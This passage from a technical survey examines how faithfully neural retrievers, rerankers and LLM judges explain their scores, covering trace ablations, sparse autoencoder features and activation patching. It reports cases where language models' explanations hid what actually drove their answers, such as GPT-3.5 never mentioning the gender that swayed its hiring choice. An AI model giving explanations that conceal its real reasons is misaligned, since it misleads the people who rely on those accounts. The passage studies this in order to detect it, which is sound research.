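| Trace without the names needed to answer | 76.11 |
| Summary of the evidence in the trace, repeated | 75.89 |
| The question, repeated | 75.57 |
| A neutral sentence, repeated | 74.50 |
| Trace written for another question | 70.82 |

Replacing the original trace with one from another question lowers Recall@3 by 5.88 points, so the content of the text clearly affects the ranking. This drop is larger than the benefit of the right reasoning, because replacing the trace with the neutral sentence "Let me look through the retrieved chunks." lowers Recall@3 by only 2.20 points. The other 3.68 points seem to come from the harm done by a misleading trace. The original trace scores only 1.13 points higher than repeating the question.

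A sentence with no information about the question can work this well because its tokens have contextual vectors, which include information about the question and all the candidates that precede the sentence. The visible words don't reliably show what the network uses, as with "of" and "shingles" in ColBERT.

A reader would use the quotations and candidate numbers to check the reasoning against the passages. Removing either changed Recall@3 by at most 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant. Removing the quotations shortened the average trace from 881 tokens to 535, so more than a third of the text had almost no effect on Recall@3.

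Names that a question requires but doesn't mention mattered more. For example, to find out where the actor who played Sauron was born, we first need the name Sala Baker. Deleting such names from the traces lowered the score by 0.59 points. When Yan and colleagues discarded the trace and added to the question only the needed names that the trace had mentioned, Recall@3 rose to 77.78, higher than with the whole trace. This isn't a practical method, because the language model that selected the names had access to the answers and the relevant passages. But the result suggests that the trace helps partly by supplying the right names, whether or not the argument around them is sound.

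The ranking also depends little on how a trace ends, since cutting every trace off after 256 tokens lowered Recall@3 by only 0.26 points. Yan and colleagues train the trace-writing model only to improve the ranking, and they acknowledge that its traces may not be correct or readable.

### Comparing stated reasons with measured causes

Replacing the reasoning shows whether the text affects the score, but not whether the reasons in the text are the ones that mattered. *Walk the Talk?* tests the latter for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. It compares how much each part of a question affects the answer with how often the explanation mentions that part.

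In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, personality and age, but never gender.

The method measures the effect of such an edit by how far the answer probabilities move. If $P(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before the edit and $P'(y)$ the probability afterwards, the effect is

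$$\sum_y P'(y)\log\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)} .$$

An edit that changes nothing has an effect of 0. Swapping the genders has an effect of 0.70 log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, but gender has a mention rate of 0. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and mention rates of a question's parts. A score of 1 means the explanations mention the parts in proportion to their effects.

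The researchers used 30 questions that test for social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. They had another language model write the edits and collected 50 responses to each version of a question. Because each question has only a few parts, they estimated the scores with a statistical model that shares information between questions. Under that model, each range in brackets has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

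| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The ranges overlap too much to say which model was most faithful, but the explanations were clearly incomplete. In one medical question, Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answers (0.32), but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

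A single score also may not show what kind of information an explanation omits. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social bias questions, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o more often declined to choose between two people when the question mentioned a trait such as their wealth, and its explanations cited the question's ambiguity rather than the trait.

The prompts asked the models to reason step by step, so reasoning before answering evidently doesn't guarantee that the text mentions what influenced the answer. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the result may not hold for newer ones. We could test a reranker the same way by lengthening a passage, moving its answer towards the end or repeating a name, then checking whether the reranker's reasoning mentions the changes that affected its score.

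### Judges that see a misleading label

Another way to test an explanation is to change something that should have no influence. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) did this with five open language models, of seven to nine billion parameters, that judged which of two summaries was better. In most of their experiments, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so there was little reason to prefer either. They kept the texts the same and varied the labels, which attributed a summary to a language model or to an older extraction program.

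In one experiment, the judges first saw reversed labels and then the correct ones. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped, as they still changed it in 76% to 82% of cases. This second prompt was meant to get the judges to reason before giving a verdict, but the printed version puts the verdict first, so it may not be a good test of whether the order matters.

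A stricter procedure reduced the verdict changes to between 5% and 22%. The judges had to write notes with quotations from the texts, then score the summaries using only those notes. When the labels were hidden, they called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie. Ties alone don't seem to explain the stability, because the prompt with four criteria also produced ties in 71% to 84% of pairs, and its verdicts changed far more often.

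When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, both the verdicts and the explanations changed. With the ordinary prompt, the verdicts shifted towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding, such as praise for detail. With the stricter procedure, the verdicts shifted by at most 2 points, and 15% to 26% of the explanations used such language.

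Some of their other figures are hard to interpret. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite, they report that explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 under misleading labels, even when the verdict stayed the same. By their formula, this implies a cosine of about −0.5 to −0.6 between the embeddings, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict. The figure might instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. They also give no confidence intervals, so the large differences between procedures are more trustworthy than the small ones between models.

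### What these tests can miss

*Walk the Talk?* criticises the word-insertion test by Atanasova and colleagues for examining the explanation of the edited input, which may not represent the explanation of the original. The paper also prefers editing whole concepts to editing single words, because explanations usually refer to concepts. Its method counts mentions of concepts in the explanations of both the original and the edited questions, but the paper acknowledges problems when concepts are correlated.

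Editing one concept at a time has the same weakness as deleting one word at a time. If either "villain" or "Sauron" is enough for the verdict, editing only one of them doesn't change it. Neither then seems to matter, and an explanation that rightly mentions both would look unfaithful.

No short explanation can list every influence, so a correlation below 1 doesn't prove that an explanation is bad. But brevity doesn't justify leaving gender out of every explanation in the nursing example, where swapping the applicants' genders reversed the choice.

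Passing a test is weaker evidence for an explanation than failing is against it. A judge that always chose the first summary and called it "clearer" would be unaffected by any label, but its explanation would still be false. Tapwal and colleagues therefore describe stability under irrelevant changes as necessary but not sufficient.

### Citations in generated answers

Chatbots that look up passages before replying often cite them, and readers can easily mistake a citation for an explanation of the answer. Suppose a chatbot answers the question about the bad guy in Lord of the Rings with "Sauron" and cites the Sala Baker passage. The citation is correct because the passage supports the answer, but the language model probably learned the name during training and would have given the same answer without the passage.

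We can check this by replacing "Sauron" in the passage with an invented name. If the answer changes to the invented name, the passage determined it. If the answer remains "Sauron", the model may have relied on its training or on another retrieved passage, so we would have to edit every passage that contains the name.

Retrieved text matters more when the answer can't have been in the training data. Yan and colleagues tested this with questions about long conversations, giving each of three GPT models the three highest-ranked excerpts. Reranking the same 50 candidates before choosing those three raised the word overlap between the models' answers and the reference answers by 16 to 19 points out of 100, so the answers depended heavily on which excerpts the models received. But the experiment didn't involve citations, and an average effect can't show that a particular cited excerpt produced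 a particular answer.

Even if the chatbot did base its answer on the cited passage, the citation doesn't explain why the retriever found that passage. The chatbot may have used the sentence about Sauron, while the dense retriever may have ranked the passage highly because it was short or had "Lord of the Rings" near the beginning.

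## Explaining scores by features inside the embedding

Token attributions can show that "guy" and "villain" contributed to a score, but not which concept the encoder matched. To find that out, researchers look for recurring properties in the embeddings. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents each embedding with a few features from a large dictionary. If a feature for fictional villains were active in both texts, an explanation could name it even if the texts shared no words.

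The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network can represent more properties than its vectors have dimensions by giving each property its own direction. This works only if few of the properties are present in any one text. The hypothesis would explain why single coordinates are hard to interpret.

### From an embedding to a sparse code

Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, use a common design. For an embedding $x$, the SAE calculates

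$$h=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,h+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a value. The TopK rule keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, which leaves the sparse code $h$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. To rebuild the embedding, the decoder multiplies each direction by its value in $h$, then adds up the results and a fixed vector $b_{\text{dec}}$.

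Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the reconstruction loss $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the original and rebuilt embeddings. No one specifies in advance which concepts the features should represent. A dictionary usually has many times more features than the embedding has dimensions, and $K$ is often between 32 and 256.

### Splitting a score into features

Let $a_i$ be the values in the query's code, $c_j$ those in the document's code, and $w_i$ the feature directions, scaled to length 1. The dot product of the two embeddings is then

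$$q\cdot d=\sum_i a_i c_i+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i c_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)+R .$$

The first sum contains the features active in both texts, the ones an explanation normally lists. The second contains cross-terms between different features. The remainder $R$ contains every term involving the fixed vector or the reconstruction errors.

The cross-terms would be zero if all the feature directions were at right angles, but a space can't hold more such directions than it has dimensions. Suppose the query's only active feature has direction (1, 0) and the document's only active feature has direction (0.6, 0.8), both with a value of 1. The score is 0.6, but the explanation would be empty because the texts share no features.

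Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the 1,024-dimensional embeddings of E5-large. The average cosine between two feature directions was only 0.04, which they take as evidence that the features are independent. But small cross-terms between different features can add up. If two texts each have 32 equally strong features and share five of them, the shared features contribute 5 units to the score. The other 1,019 pairs would contribute about 41 units if each had a cosine of 0.04. Negative cross-terms probably cancel many of the positive ones, but a low average cosine alone doesn't justify leaving cross-terms out.

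The reconstruction error matters too, because it may contain the detail that separates a document from its closest competitor. Ranking documents using only the rebuilt embeddings is one way to check this. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, did so for the single-vector retriever SimLM, after training SAEs on about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO. Kang and colleagues used the same collection and the encoder BGE-base. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO queries.

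| Retriever | Original embeddings | Rebuilt from 32 features | Rebuilt from 128 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLM | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.371 |
| BGE-base | 0.361 | 0.298 | 0.346 |

With 128 features, the rebuilt embeddings keep 90% of SimLM's ranking quality and 96% of BGE's. Kang and colleagues added a second training objective, which penalises changes in how a query's scores are distributed over related documents. This raised the score for ranking by the sparse codes alone from 0.276 to 0.331. BGE's rebuilt embeddings lost more ranking quality on other datasets, where the score fell from 0.370 to 0.341.

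### How a feature gets its label

A feature starts out as a number in a list. To label it, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. They can test the label by giving it to a language model along with new texts and asking which ones activate the feature. If the label is good, the model should be right more often than chance.

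Another test checks whether a feature is coherent enough to label. Park and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't activate it, and asked for the odd one out. The model was right in 85.9% of cases for the SAE with 32 active features but only 76.4% for the one with 128, compared with 10% for guessing. So the SAE with 128 active features preserved the ranking better, but its features were harder to interpret.

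Some labels are plainly wrong or too narrow. For a passage on what divorce lawyers charge, one of the strongest features in Kang and colleagues' SAE is labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". It may respond to the word "court" in several senses. For the query "best wr in nfl history", a feature is labelled "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", which seems to describe the labelling procedure, not American football. Shin and Kim found a feature that responds to "Ajax" as a football club, a ship and a Greek hero. A feature like this is tied to a word even though it comes from inside the embedding.

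Park and colleagues also tested the labels with human annotators. Given the labels and strengths of a passage's features, annotators picked the right passage out of ten 94.3% of the time. In a second task, they received a query, two passages and the features of all three, and had to predict which passage SimLM ranked higher. They were right 90.3% of the time when both passages were relevant and in the top 1,000, and 92.1% of the time when SimLM had retrieved an irrelevant passage and missed a relevant one.

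The last result is the most interesting, because annotators who chose the relevant passage would have been wrong every time. But the annotators could have compared the feature numbers and strengths without using the labels. To measure how much the labels helped, we would need to test people's accuracy on the same features with the labels removed or shuffled.

### Steering a search by changing a feature

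If a feature affects retrieval, changing its value should change the results. For the query "What is the primary focus of a university education?", Kang and colleagues strengthened a feature labelled with employment and wages, then rebuilt the query's embedding. The number of top-five results related to the feature rose from two to three. Strengthening a feature for growth and learning raised it from three to five. But the effect isn't reliable. In another example, strengthening a feature for "energy, transformation, healing" left the number of related results at zero.

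Shin and Kim tried the opposite, setting a feature for industrial safety to zero in a query about updated safety guidelines. The original top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about regulations moved up.

These examples show that features can be used to control a search, but they are weaker evidence of why the original search gave its results. Adding any direction to a query moves it towards documents that lie in that direction, and the feature's label was written from documents of that kind. The feature might have contributed almost nothing before someone strengthened it.

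Kang and colleagues' most striking result has a similar problem. They took each query's strongest feature and increased it only in the documents already known to be relevant. At the highest setting, a relevant document came first for every query. A large enough increase would probably have this effect whatever the feature meant. They describe the relationship between their features and retrieval results as correlational and don't guarantee that changing a feature will have the desired effect.

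### Latent features can be words

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat SAE features as a vocabulary for BM25. They train an SAE on a retriever's token vectors, before any pooling, using general web text and no relevance labels. The SAE has 32,768 features, of which 16 are active for each token. For every document, they add up each feature's values over all the tokens and take the square root. BM25 then uses the result in place of the number of times a word occurs.

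The table gives the average nDCG@10 on the 15 datasets of BEIR, where BM25 with ordinary words scored 0.419.

| Encoder | Its own scoring method | BM25 with its features |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without retrieval training | – | 0.245 |
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic (nomic-embed-text-v1.5) | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

The features of the two single-vector retrievers, Contriever and Nomic, ranked documents at least as well as the retrievers' own scores. Plain BERT's features ranked them poorly, so the useful features seem to come mainly from retrieval training.

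Clavié and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort the features into three types by what they represent. About a third were lexical, such as one that responds to "bridge" in any context. Around 10% represented a narrow meaning, such as the one shared by "buy" and "purchase". Most of the rest covered a broad topic, such as archaeology. The researchers reviewed 500 of these classifications and agreed with all of them, though people may agree more readily when they check a given answer than when they classify the features independently.

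This makes it hard to separate surface explanations sharply from latent ones. A shared word can itself be a latent factor if the encoder has a feature for it, as the readable word lists from DPR's embeddings also suggested. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the query "when does the fall start" and the right passage share features for solstices and October weather, and one labelled "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts". An explanation that cites the word "fall" would be partly right, but it would leave out the season, which distinguishes the passage from one about falling objects.

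The BM25 formula explains the new score exactly, since the features' contributions add up to it, but it doesn't explain Contriever's original cosine score. On LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the weaknesses of single-vector retrieval, Contriever placed only 2.7% of the relevant documents in its top 20, while BM25 with Contriever's features placed 51.0%. The token vectors therefore contained much useful information that didn't improve Contriever's own ranking nearly as much, so finding a feature in a retriever's token vectors doesn't prove that it influenced the retriever's score.

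### Xetrieval, step by step

Cai and colleagues worry instead that a document's embedding may affect the score through properties that an SAE fails to pick out as readable features, for instance because the text only implies them. Their method, Xetrieval, is meant to make these properties easier to find.

First, the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes three texts about each training document: a summary, a description of what the document could be used for, and a set of questions with answers. The retriever, which is e5-large in most experiments, turns each text into an embedding. For each type of text, a small network called an elicitor learns to predict that text's embedding from the original document's embedding. After training on 11,796 documents from Stack Exchange, the elicitors can produce three extra vectors, called elicited views, for any document without DeepSeek-V3 writing more text.

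Next, an SAE learns a shared dictionary from the embeddings of queries, documents and the written texts. It keeps up to 256 features active at a time. The language model Qwen3-32B labels each feature in at most eight words.

Xetrieval explains a score by listing the features active in both the query and at least one of the document's four vectors (the original embedding and the three views). For comparison, Cai and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE without the views.

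One of their examples pairs a question about Karl Marx's account of profit in "Value, Price and Profit" with a passage describing how the employing capitalist extracts surplus value from the labourer. The two methods explain the match as follows.

| Method | Label of the shared feature | Active in the passage's original embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks | yes |
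| Ordinary SAE | Detailed explanations of concepts | yes |
| Xetrieval | Capitalist employment and wage labor | yes |
| Xetrieval | Surplus value and capitalist profit | no |
| Xetrieval | Prices, wages, and income distribution | no |

The ordinary SAE's labels would fit a passage on almost any economic theory, so they can't explain why this passage should outrank one on inflation. Xetrieval's labels identify what the query and passage have in common. They are also easier to test, because they specify more precisely which texts should activate the feature.

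More specific explanations aren't necessarily more faithful. The retriever may have responded to the passage's explanatory style, even if a reader would prefer the label about surplus value. Two of Xetrieval's three features are active only in the elicited views. These views contain no information about the passage beyond what is in its original embedding, but the elicitors learned to imitate texts written by a language model. A feature found only in a view might therefore reflect what such texts typically emphasise.

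Some evidence suggests that the views emphasise different things from the original score. When the query's similarity to the three views was added to the original score, e5-large's average nDCG@10 over seven datasets rose from 61.5 to 64.2. If the views only restated the original score, adding them would not have changed the ranking.

### Removing features from the original embedding

Cai and colleagues address this problem by testing the selected features on the original document embedding $z$. If $\Pi_S$ extracts the part of a vector that lies along the selected directions and $b$ is the decoder's fixed vector, they calculate

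$$z_{\text{erased}}=z-\Pi_S(z-b),\qquad z_{\text{retained}}=b+\Pi_S(z-b) .$$

Erasure removes the selected directions, and retention keeps only those. $\Pi_S$ treats all the directions together, so it removes the overlap between them only once. Cai and colleagues then rescale the new embedding and measure its cosine with the unchanged query.

The seven datasets cover questions that require reasoning, ordinary search questions, dialogue, news, tweets and arguments. On all seven, erasing Xetrieval's features lowered the average cosine more than erasing the ordinary SAE's features did, and retaining Xetrieval's features raised it more than retaining the ordinary SAE's did.

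This looks like strong evidence that the features produced the score, but the way they were chosen makes a drop likely in advance. Take a single direction $w$ and embeddings of length 1, and ignore $b$. If $s$ is the original cosine, erasing $w$ from the document changes it to

$$s'=\frac{s-(q\cdot w)(z\cdot w)}{\sqrt{1-(z\cdot w)^2}} .$$

A feature that is active in both texts will usually have positive values of $q\cdot w$ and $z\cdot w$, so the numerator falls. The denominator also falls, because rescaling makes up for the lost length, and this can cancel the drop in the numerator. But when the components are small, the cosine still falls if $q\cdot w$ is more than about half of $z\cdot w$. Many directions would meet this condition, whether or not they represented a concept.

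For example, suppose the query is (0.6, 0.8) and the document is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.96. Erasing the first axis from the document leaves (0, 0.6), which rescales to (0, 1). The cosine falls to 0.80, but we can't tell from this what the first axis means.

One of the two controls in the appendix erases features that are active in the document but not shared with the query, which raised the average cosine. The formula also predicts this, because when $q\cdot w$ is close to 0, erasure hardly changes the numerator but shrinks the denominator. The control confirms that it matters whether the query has the feature, as we would expect with any dictionary.

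The other control uses the same number of features from Xetrieval and the ordinary SAE for each pair of texts. This is more informative, since both methods choose features shared with the query. But part of Xetrieval's advantage could come from having more features to choose from. For example, if the ordinary SAE finds 20 shared features and Xetrieval finds 60, the test compares all 20 of the SAE's features with Xetrieval's 20 strongest.

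A further control would settle whether the trained directions are special. It would apply the same selection rule to an untrained SAE and erase the same number of its most strongly shared features. If the cosine fell as much as with the trained SAE, the selection rule would explain the result. If it fell much less, training would have found directions that are particularly important to the retriever's scores. Cai and colleagues already have an untrained SAE, but they used it only to test the labels.

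Even that control would not test the labels, because we could shuffle them without changing any erasure result. To test the label in the Marx example, we could rewrite the passage so that it no longer deals with surplus value but keeps its length and most of its words. If the label is right and the feature matters, the feature's activation and the original score should both fall, and by more than they would after an equally large edit elsewhere in the passage.

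### Features that matter for a whole dataset

In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues changed features across entire datasets. They used 30% of the queries to look for features that were active in both the query and the document more often when the document was relevant than when it wasn't. They then weakened or strengthened these key features in all queries and documents and ranked the results for the remaining 70% of queries.

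Weakening the key features made the ranking worse on most datasets, while strengthening them preserved or improved it. Strengthening the same number of other features made the ranking worse. The exception was Signal-1M, a collection of tweets. Cai and colleagues suggest that short tweets on many subjects have few useful features in common. However, erasure lowered the cosine on Signal-1M, as it did on the other six datasets.

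This experiment has better controls than erasure because it tests the features on new queries and measures the ranking itself. But it uses embeddings rebuilt from the sparse codes, and the features were chosen because they relate to relevance across many queries. It can show that a group of features is useful for finding arguments or news articles, but not that any of them produced a particular document's score.

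### Random dictionaries with good test results

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raise a more general doubt about how researchers test SAEs. They built artificial data from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. The best, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Rebuilding embeddings well is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

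When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, the type Park and colleagues used, recovered three. The choice of SAE can evidently matter a great deal, though the data were artificial and the researchers gave each SAE the right number of active features.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the token vectors of real language models, along with baseline versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. On a test of how well labels predict activations, the baselines scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAEs 0.90. When a single feature had to detect a concept such as a text's language, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. On a test of causal editing, such as changing the country a model assigns to Paris without changing the language spoken there, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs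 0.72.

One reason may be the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will lie close to a group of related texts by chance. A language model can then give those directions sensible labels.

Some baselines were less random than others. In the one that came closest to the trained SAEs, training could move each direction as long as its cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. This allows a learned component of length 0.6, which is large in a space with thousands of dimensions. With fixed directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. Training therefore helped, but the usual tests can give a high score to a dictionary that has learned much less than it seems.

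Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs, and they did not study retrievers. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Xetrieval's labels did predict activations better than an untrained SAE's labels. But we can't infer from this whether erasing untrained features would affect the score similarly.

### Are the labels just more rationales?

A language model writes each label from examples, without access to the encoder's calculations, so a label can be plausible but wrong, like any other written explanation. But the examples come from the retriever's embeddings, as with the descriptions of document groups that Valentini and colleagues tested. The label is therefore based on the retriever's behaviour, though not on the feature's effect on a particular score.

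The labels can describe only what the dictionary has features for. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that Xetrieval may need new training data for other languages or specialist fields. A dictionary learned from Stack Exchange, for example, might lack a feature for a legal doctrine and so describe a passage about it only in general terms. Park and colleagues likewise expect their features to be incomplete and to depend on the training data. Clavié and colleagues, however, found that one dictionary learned from general web text supported good retrieval on many datasets. Even so, two dictionaries could rank documents equally well and still divide the embedding into different features.

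Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend SAEs by distinguishing between detecting or changing a known concept and discovering a new one. For known concepts, simpler methods often work better. In one evaluation they discuss, classifiers based on SAE features did not outperform classifiers based on the original vectors in 113 tasks. But the simpler methods need the concept as an input, whereas an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to test.

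Explaining a retrieval score often belongs to the second kind, because we don't know beforehand what influenced it. An SAE might suggest that a retriever scores a certain style of explanation higher, and researchers could then vary that style in the text. Features are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but Peng and colleagues don't show that they cause a retriever's scores.

### Interventions inside the encoder

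Researchers can also look for causes by changing a calculation inside the encoder while it processes a text. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) did this in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* to learn how TAS-Balanced responds to the number of times a query word occurs in a document, one of the signals BM25 uses explicitly.

Their method, activation patching, starts with two nearly identical documents. For the query "average snowfall nyc", both contain the sentence "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." One ends with an extra "snowfall" and the other with a filler word, so they have the same length. The encoder processes both, and the researchers store its internal vectors for the version with the extra "snowfall". They then run the other version again but replace the output of one component with the stored output.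 If the three scores are $s_{\text{word}}$, $s_{\text{filler}}$ and $s_{\text{patched}}$, the effect of the component is

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{word}}-s_{\text{filler}}} .$$

A value of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means it raised the score by as much as the extra word did. For example, if the score is 0.80 with the extra word, 0.70 with the filler and 0.76 after patching, the effect is 0.6. Repeating this for different layers, token positions and attention heads shows where the encoder carries the signal.

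TAS-Balanced has six layers with 12 attention heads each. Chen and colleagues found a group of heads in the earlier layers that detect repeated tokens. These heads pass a signal about term frequency to later heads, which use it to calculate the document's relevance. The encoder seems to have learned something like BM25's term count. Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers prefer documents that repeat a name, and this mechanism may explain that preference in TAS-Balanced.

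The experiment is closer to a causal test than a word list or a heatmap is, but it covers only one property of one small encoder. Chen and colleagues also chose the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose scores changed most when they edited the documents, so the signal may be weaker for typical queries. Adding "snowfall" after the end of a sentence is an unusual way to repeat a word.

*Pathway to Relevance* (2025), a study of rerankers, points out that activation patching measures only a component's indirect effect on the output. If replacing a head's output raises the score, the head may have acted through any of the later components. Path patching, a related method, traces the signal from one component to the next.

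*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for such experiments on retrieval models. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) repeats and extends the term-frequency experiment. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) applies the approach to other languages and to the rule that adding irrelevant words should not raise a document's score.

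Patching needs two texts that differ in a known property, so researchers must already have a property to test, and an SAE could help them find one. If a feature seems to represent surplus value, for instance, they could write pairs of passages that differ only in whether they discuss it, then use patching to find which parts of the encoder are responsible for the difference in score.
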